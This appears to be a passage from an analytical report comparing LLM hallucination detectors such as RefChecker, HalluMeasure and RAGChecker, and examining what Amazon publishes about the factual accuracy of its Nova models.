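The preprint's abstract reports a gain of 6.8 to 26.1 points over earlier methods, and the published abstract reports 18.2 to 27.2. The ranges differ because they come from different model pairings, not because RefChecker improved. The preprint's range is for Claude 2 paired with GPT-4. The published range is for GPT-4 as both extractor and checker, and the preprint's appendix already included those scores. The low end rose mainly because using GPT-4 for both works much better with noisy context.

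The two ranges also compare RefChecker with different methods. The preprint subtracts the best earlier score in each column, although its text names only FacTool. The published paper always subtracts FacTool's score, even though SelfCheckGPT has a higher Pearson correlation when the context is accurate. With the published scores, RefChecker's gain over the best other method in each column is 18.2 to 24.2 points. The older range still appears in the published paper's list of contributions.

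Even the corrected range is a best case, because Hu and colleagues picked the winning pair after seeing the results on the same benchmark. Other pairs do far worse. With GPT-4 as extractor and RepC as checker, the Pearson correlation for noisy context is 28.2, below all three earlier methods. The comparison also put the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because their developers had designed them for answers from memory. SelfCheckGPT and FActScore used GPT-3.5 Turbo as their checker, and FActScore extracted its claims with a version of InstructGPT. FacTool is the fairest comparison because it used GPT-4 for both steps, and RefChecker still beats it by a wide margin.

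A user may only want to know whether an answer contains any unsupported claim. On that task, the GPT-4 pair's F1 for flawed answers is 96.0 with zero context, 72.3 with noisy context and 64.5 with accurate context, compared with 89.5, 62.2 and 50.6 for FacTool. The 64.5 is still modest, because the accurate-context setting covers summaries and similar tasks, where the reference is most reliable.

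RefChecker's advantage shrinks on SelfCheckGPT's own data, about 240 biographies written by GPT-3. The best pair in the published paper, the fine-tuned Mistral extractor with GPT-4, scores 81.0 for Pearson correlation and 83.9 for Spearman, against 78.3 on both for SelfCheckGPT. Both versions of the paper say that 11 of 15 pairs beat SelfCheckGPT, but only nine do in the preprint's table.

The highest scores in that table, 87.7 and 89.2, come from GPT-4 with Claude 2 as the checker. This is surprising because Claude 2 is the worst checker on KnowHalBench. The likely reason is that the test in the table treats Neutral and Contradiction claims the same, so confusing the two doesn't lower Claude 2's score.

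### Adding step-by-step reasoning

Another Amazon team published a competing tool in the same conference proceedings as RefChecker. *HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) also splits an answer into claims, but it writes them as short sentences and has the checker reason before deciding. Claude 3 Sonnet writes one to three sentences comparing each claim with the source, then chooses a label.

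The labels are "supported", "contradicted", "absent", "partially supported" and "unevaluatable". A claim is partially supported if it contains a small slip, such as stating as fact that revenue rose when the article says it rose "according to the company". For claims with errors, the model reasons again and picks one of ten error types, such as a wrong number, an exaggeration or an overgeneralization.

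Akbar and colleagues tested RefChecker on 30 summaries of technology news, 20 by a Cohere model and 10 by people. Its best F1 was 0.77, with Claude 2 as the checker. The table shows HalluMeasure's results and its cost per summary.

| HalluMeasure setup | F1 | Seconds | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in one call, no reasoning | 0.76 | 9 | 6,300 |
| All claims in one call, with reasoning | 0.85 | 40 | 10,100 |
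| One call per claim, no reasoning | 0.79 | 42 | 81,500 |
| One call per claim, with reasoning | 0.87 | 77 | 133,100 |

HalluMeasure's ten-point lead over RefChecker is based on very few summaries. The reported precision and recall are consistent with a set containing 20 flawed summaries, where RefChecker caught 15 with four false alarms and HalluMeasure caught 17 with two. The best version of HalluMeasure without reasoning differs from RefChecker by a single false alarm.

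HalluMeasure also ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, a newer model than the Claude 2 that RefChecker used. When Akbar and colleagues replaced Sonnet with Command R+ or Mistral Large, HalluMeasure's F1 fell to between 0.77 and 0.79, and reasoning made almost no difference. Their rule for RefChecker may also have been too lenient. As they describe it, a summary failed only if it contained a Contradiction, while HalluMeasure also failed summaries for claims absent from the article.

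A larger test on SummEval, a public set of 1,600 labelled summaries, is more convincing. It measures AUC, the chance that a flawed summary gets a worse score than a sound one. HalluMeasure scored 0.80 with reasoning and 0.78 without it, while RefChecker scored 0.74 to 0.75 depending on the checker. RefChecker's score did count Neutral claims in this test. Vectara's HHEM, a small classifier, judges the whole summary at once. It scored 0.77, so splitting the text into triplets gave RefChecker no advantage here.

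Reasoning about all claims in one call looks like the best compromise, since it loses only two points of F1 and uses less than a tenth of the prompt tokens. The error-type labels are much less reliable. HalluMeasure's macro-F1 for them was 0.33, and the human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Answers from stronger models

KnowHalBench's answers come from old models, and a detector's scores may not carry over to new ones. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that how well they worked depended on both the task and the model that wrote the answers. Those detectors rely on signals such as a model's stated confidence or internal activity, so OpenHalDet does not rank RefChecker, but RefChecker's accuracy probably also varies with the task and the model.

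In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked two models questions about the financial reports of large American companies and ran several detectors on the answers. These included RefChecker and two toolkits for evaluating RAG systems, RAGAS and TruLens, all using GPT-4.1. They also asked GPT-4.1, in a single prompt, whether the whole answer was "supported and grounded" in the source.

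| Detector | Qwen3 0.6B answers: recall / F1 (%) | GPT-4.1 mini answers: recall / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 68.8 / 75.9 | 12.0 / 20.6 |
| Single GPT-4.1 prompt | 85.9 / 80.9 | 39.8 / 55.9 |
| RAGAS | 89.8 / 77.7 | 77.1 / 76.2 |
| TruLens | 53.9 / 67.3 | 96.4 / 65.0 |

RefChecker did reasonably well on answers from the tiny Qwen model but missed nearly nine out of ten flagged answers from GPT-4.1 mini. The single prompt did better on both sets of answers with much less work.

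Much of this gap may come from the scoring. Tan and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated only if RefChecker found a Contradiction, so an answer full of Neutral claims passed. The single prompt tested for support, which such an answer lacks. The rule is especially unsuitable for financial questions, because a growth rate the model calculated often does not appear in the report, so a checker may well label it Neutral. Tan and colleagues also chose thresholds for RAGAS and TruLens that gave the highest F1, but kept RefChecker's rule fixed.

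The truth labels are uncertain too, because they come from models. LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported passages, labelled the answers, and Tan and colleagues kept those where at least one of two LLM judges agreed with its label. They suspect that some of the passages it marked were actually supported. Such mistakes would lower the recall of any detector that correctly accepted those answers, and could explain part of the single prompt's own fall from 86% to 40%.

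The test therefore shows that looking only for Contradictions is a poor way to use RefChecker on fluent answers from a stronger model. It does not show how the tool would have done with Neutral claims counted as hallucinations. Finding that out would only require recounting the labels RefChecker had already produced.

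## What Amazon reports about factual accuracy in Nova

*Responsible use*, a page in AWS's user guide for the first generation of Nova models, lists eight dimensions of responsible AI. It defines one of them, veracity and robustness, as "Achieving correct system outputs, even with unexpected or adversarial inputs". The others are fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, governance and transparency.

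The definition sets no pass mark, and it doesn't specify whether an output must be true or only match its source. A summary can match its source and still be false. AWS's service card for one of its newer models, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), describes the model's intended uses and limits and is more specific. It warns that answers may contradict the prompt (a failure of faithfulness), contradict facts that trusted outside sources confirm (a failure of factuality), or omit something the customer expects. Judging whether Nova meets the aim would require a score for each kind of error and a measure of how much the scores worsen when the input is odd or hostile. Amazon has published only a few of these numbers.

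### Scores in the technical reports

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), first issued in 2024, describes a test of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro on 2,706 questions from CRAG, a public benchmark for RAG. Each question comes with five web pages. Amazon cut the pages into pieces of at most 1,000 characters and gave the model the 20 pieces most similar to the question. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the model's answer with the expected one.

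For its next, larger model, Amazon switched to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, and let the model search the web (Amazon, 2025, *Amazon Nova Premier*). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests. Amazon ran the rival models itself.

| Model | CRAG | SimpleQA with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 43.1 | not reported |
| Nova Lite | 43.8 | not reported |
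| Nova Pro | 50.3 | 84.6 |
| Nova Premier | not reported | 86.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite and Pro | not reported | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.6 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not reported | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4.5 | not reported | 89.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.9 | not reported |

Nova Pro scored about the same as its rivals on CRAG, where the margins of error are nearly two points either way. Nova Premier scored below all three rival models on SimpleQA, though its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be due to chance. It trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost five points, which is too much to be due to chance.

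CRAG scores measure how often a RAG system gives the right answer, not how faithful the model is to the retrieved passages. The remaining 49.7% of Nova Pro's answers is not a hallucination rate. Amazon's grading prompt allows only "Correct" and "Incorrect", so "I don't know" presumably gets the same grade as an invented answer. The prompt also accepts extra information as long as nothing conflicts, which lets unsupported details through. GPT-4 Turbo isn't given the retrieved passages when grading, so its grades don't show whether a correct answer came from them or from the model's memory.

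The SimpleQA scores have a similar gap. SimpleQA grades wrong answers separately from questions the model declines to answer, but Amazon reports only the share of correct answers. It also gives no score without web search, so readers can learn little from the result about what Premier makes up when it answers from memory.

*Amazon Nova 2*, the technical report on the second generation, includes neither benchmark, so the reports don't show whether Nova became better at answering from retrieved text between generations. The omission is odd because Nova 2 Lite has its own web search tool, and Amazon had already run SimpleQA with search on two earlier models.

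Amazon does report large gains on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Nova 2 Pro scored 81.6%, up from 69.1% for the first Nova Pro, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 87%. On this test, the model only has to pick one of up to ten options, whereas a long written answer gives it many more chances to add a false claim.

RealKIE-FCC, in which a model extracts key information from documents, is the closest thing to a grounding test in the Nova 2 report. Nova 2 Pro scored 67.0, compared with 49.7 for the first Nova Pro, 62.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.7 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Amazon had people correct the answer key and published the corrected version, so others can repeat the test. The score seems to measure how closely the extracted text matches the correct text. If so, it counts misread characters, missing entries and invented entries together,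 and someone would have to examine the individual errors to separate them.

### Tests of "hallucination" and faithfulness

In the first report, Amazon uses the heading "hallucination" for scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions. One of these scores, "irrelevance", measures how often a model correctly calls no function when none of the available ones can help. Nova Pro scored 65.1%, Nova Lite 49.1% and GPT-4o 82.9%. This matters to anyone building an agent, but the test doesn't measure whether the claims in an answer are factually accurate.

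A claim checker would be most useful for summaries, since the source document is available to check against. Amazon instead scored summaries of literary stories with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of their wording overlaps with a reference summary. Nova Pro scored 19.8, plus or minus 8.7 points, the highest score in the comparison. Even a precise ROUGE-L score would be a poor measure of factual accuracy, because one wrong name or date barely lowers it.

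Amazon measured how faithfully Nova Canvas, its image generator, follows prompts. It used a metric called TIFA, in which a model answers questions about a picture to check whether it matches the prompt. Canvas scored 0.897, slightly above the five rival models. Amazon reports no comparable check of Nova's written answers against their sources.

### Veracity in the responsible AI evaluations

The technical reports also have sections on responsible AI. In the first report, Amazon writes that it used selected training data, fine-tuning and human feedback to improve the dimensions that govern model behaviour, including veracity. It built private benchmarks with examples for each of the eight dimensions but gives no results from them. The public benchmarks it names are BOLD, RealToxicityPrompts and MM-SafetyBench, which concern bias, toxic language and safety.

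Amazon's separate paragraph on robustness lists only security risks: the theft of sensitive data, unauthorized actions, attacks on the service's availability and malicious content. The list omits false answers to oddly worded questions, which would also violate Amazon's definition.

In its reports on Premier and Nova 2, Amazon lists veracity among the dimensions its internal benchmarks cover. It describes the outcome for Premier as "consistent rejection of unsafe or ambiguous prompts" and uses nearly the same words for Nova 2, without "ambiguous". Rejecting a prompt is mainly a safety result. It can help accuracy if the model declines a question it would get wrong, but a model could reject every unsafe prompt and still give wrong dates in its other answers. Amazon doesn't describe the veracity questions or how it graded the answers, so readers can't check its statement that Nova 2 performed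 strongly.

### The Nova 2 Lite service card

The service card, which applies to the model as of 2 December 2025, has a paragraph on veracity. In it, AWS says it tested the general knowledge of Nova models without RAG on "multiple datasets" and found that they "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. AWS doesn't name the datasets or give a score.

AWS does publish percentages for other dimensions on the same card. Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts and 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that sought biased answers. All three datasets are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, but customers can compare the figures with those for a later version.

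AWS argues that performance depends on each customer's application and that customers should test the model on their own material. This is sound advice, supported by the large differences between context settings in RefChecker's benchmark. But AWS publishes safety figures even though safety also varies with the application.

On robustness, the card explains the method in more detail. AWS makes small changes to each prompt that preserve its meaning, and counts the model as correct on the prompt only if it answers every changed version correctly. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of prompt i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For N prompts, the score is then

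robustness = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

This measure is demanding, since a model that gets each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score 77% with five versions per prompt and 60% with ten. Real errors tend to cluster on the same prompts, which would raise the score. The measure improves on plain consistency because a model that repeats the same wrong answer fails. It also fits the "unexpected inputs" in Amazon's definition well. AWS does not publish a score or the number of versions per prompt.

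The card's standard for a good answer is looser than RefChecker's. AWS calls the model "effective" if a skilled human evaluator finds that its output doesn't contradict facts in the prompt, contains no toxic or unsafe language, includes all key product information and is coherent. Its example is a catalogue entry for bin bags, which the model writes from a list of features. If the entry said the bags were made from recycled plastic when the list mentioned only plastic, RefChecker should label that claim Neutral, and under the broader definition it would be a hallucination. Read literally, the claim would meet AWS's standard because it doesn't contradict the prompt. But AWS also requires all the key information, so its evaluators would catch omissions that RefChecker misses.

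AWS recommends that customers who need reliable facts give the model sources. They can connect their own documents through RAG or turn on Web Grounding, which lets Nova 2 Lite search the web and cite what it finds. AWS warns that RAG can still produce errors, and gives no accuracy figures for Web Grounding.

### The OECD report and Stanford's assessment

Amazon also described its safety practices to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that collects such reports from AI companies. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 31 October, lists veracity as one of the company's eight dimensions and as a subject of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. Amazon names no test of factual accuracy in the report and gives no result.

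This is partly because the questionnaire asks mostly about managing risk. Amazon answers that it classifies Nova's risks under its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Ordinary factual errors don't fall under any of these categories. For the models' capabilities and limitations, Amazon refers readers to its technical reports and service cards, which have the gaps described above.

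An outside assessment suggests that Amazon discloses little about its training data and computing power, not just about accuracy. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Amazon's disclosures a score of 0 or 1 on each indicator. The first 25 indicators cover training data and computing power, and Amazon gets four points on them. It earns these for disclosing its methods of acquiring data, the purpose of its synthetic data, its data-processing methods and its computing provider. It gets no points for disclosing the names of its main public datasets, the size of its training data or the instructions it gives to the people who write or label data.

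These points measure disclosure, so a low total doesn't mean that Nova's answers are unreliable. But limited disclosure does make Amazon's accuracy figures harder to interpret. Without knowing the training data, outsiders can't rule out that it included some of the MMLU-Pro questions, and they can't check a model's answers from memory against it.

### Whether Amazon uses RefChecker on Nova

Amazon does not name RefChecker among the tests in its Nova reports, the service card or its report to the OECD, so any use of it on Nova is undocumented. The only demonstrable links between the two are that Amazon developed both and that both are meant to support factually correct answers.

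The lack of any mention of RefChecker is weak evidence that Amazon did not use it. When Amazon tested Nova with FLIRT, its own method for automatically generating hostile prompts, it named the method and cited the paper. It would probably have done the same for RefChecker if the tool had played a large part in Nova's evaluation. But Amazon reveals so little about its internal veracity benchmarks that they could well include some form of claim checking.

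Amazon's list of contributors to the first Nova models names everyone who worked on them for at least a fifth of the programme and had a measurable effect on them. None of the five RefChecker authors with an Amazon affiliation is on it. The list does include a Pengfei Liu, the name of a RefChecker author from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but nothing there indicates that they are the same person. The absence of the five Amazon authors also suggests that RefChecker wasn't used, but doesn't rule it out, since another team could have run the tool without them.

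### GraphEval and RAGChecker

Amazon's researchers developed claim checking further in work separate from Nova. *GraphEval*, a 2024 workshop paper by Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, used Claude 2 to turn each answer into triplets and an NLI model to check each triplet against the source. The paper reports better accuracy than the same NLI models achieved on whole answers. It also describes the method as the first LLM-based hallucination evaluation to use knowledge graphs, although RefChecker was already available.

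*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is much more closely connected to RefChecker. It used RefChecker's software for both extraction and checking, with Llama 3 70B as the model for each step. Seven of RefChecker's ten authors also worked on RAGChecker, including all five from Amazon.

RAGChecker adds a second reference, a correct answer to the question, and checks each claim against both that answer and the retrieved passages. When a RAG system gives a wrong response, the retriever may have fetched poor passages, or the generator, the model that writes the response, may have misused good ones. Checking the response against the passages alone can't distinguish these cases.

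| | The correct answer supports the claim | The correct answer does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **A retrieved passage supports it** | Correct and grounded | Noise sensitivity |
| **No retrieved passage supports it** | Self-knowledge | Hallucination |

Suppose a user asks for the release year of "I Ran", which is 1982. If a retrieved page gives 1983 and the model copies it, the error counts towards noise sensitivity. If no retrieved page gives a year and the model answers 1983, the error is a hallucination. If the model answers 1982 without support from any page, the claim counts as self-knowledge, which Ru and colleagues regard as undesirable in a system that should rely on the pages it retrieves.

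Each measure is a share of all the claims in the answer. Two others help to locate the fault:

faithfulness = (claims in the answer that a passage supports) / (all claims in the answer)

claim recall = (claims in the correct answer that a passage supports) / (all claims in the correct answer)

Low claim recall suggests a problem with the retriever, because the passages lack the necessary facts, while low faithfulness suggests a problem with the generator. "Hallucination" has a narrower meaning here than in RefChecker, which would also count self-knowledge if the passages were the reference.

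To validate the measures, Ru and colleagues had people compare 280 pairs of answers from different RAG systems. RAGChecker's scores had a Pearson correlation of 61.9 (out of 100) with the overall human preferences, compared with 48.3 for the best earlier metric, a similarity score from the RAGAS toolkit. The preferences of two human annotators had a correlation of 70.1 with each other. RAGChecker also had the highest Pearson correlation for correctness and completeness. Ru and colleagues write that it has the strongest correlation on all three measures, but for completeness the RAGAS score has the higher Spearman correlation, 61.4 against 58.1.

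They then tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. Each system paired one of two retrievers with one of four generators, none of which was an Amazon model. The retrievers were BM25, which matches keywords, and the newer E5-Mistral, which compares meanings. The table gives percentages for four of the systems. F1 measures how well the claims in an answer match those in the correct answer, and the noise column is the sum of the two kinds of noise that Ru and colleagues report separately.

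| Retriever and generator | Claim recall | F1 | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-4 | 74.0 | 50.3 | 30.3 | 8.7 |
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 83.5 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| BM25, Llama 3 70B | 74.0 | 46.3 | 35.7 | 5.1 |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 70B | 83.5 | 50.2 | 36.0 | 3.3 |

The better retriever reduced hallucination and improved the answers overall, but the models also picked up slightly more noise. Llama 3 hallucinated less than GPT-4 but had a lower F1, partly because it was more likely to repeat whatever the passages contained.

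The noise column shows a serious limit of checking against passages alone. With GPT-4 and the better retriever, the correct answer did not support about 38% of the claims, and a retrieved passage supported roughly 85% of those. RefChecker, with the passages as its reference, should label those supported claims Entailment. Many of them may be harmless, however, because RAGChecker counts a claim as incorrect whenever the correct answer doesn't support it, even if the claim is a true extra detail. Keeping RefChecker's distinction between Neutral and Contradiction would have helped separate such details from false claims.

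RAGChecker would suit the CRAG test that Amazon ran on the first Nova models, since every item has a question, retrieved passages and an expected answer. Amazon would probably have to expand the shorter expected answers first, as Ru and colleagues did for their own benchmark. The results could then show how often the 20 passages lacked the necessary facts, and how often Nova Pro answered incorrectly even though the passages contained them.
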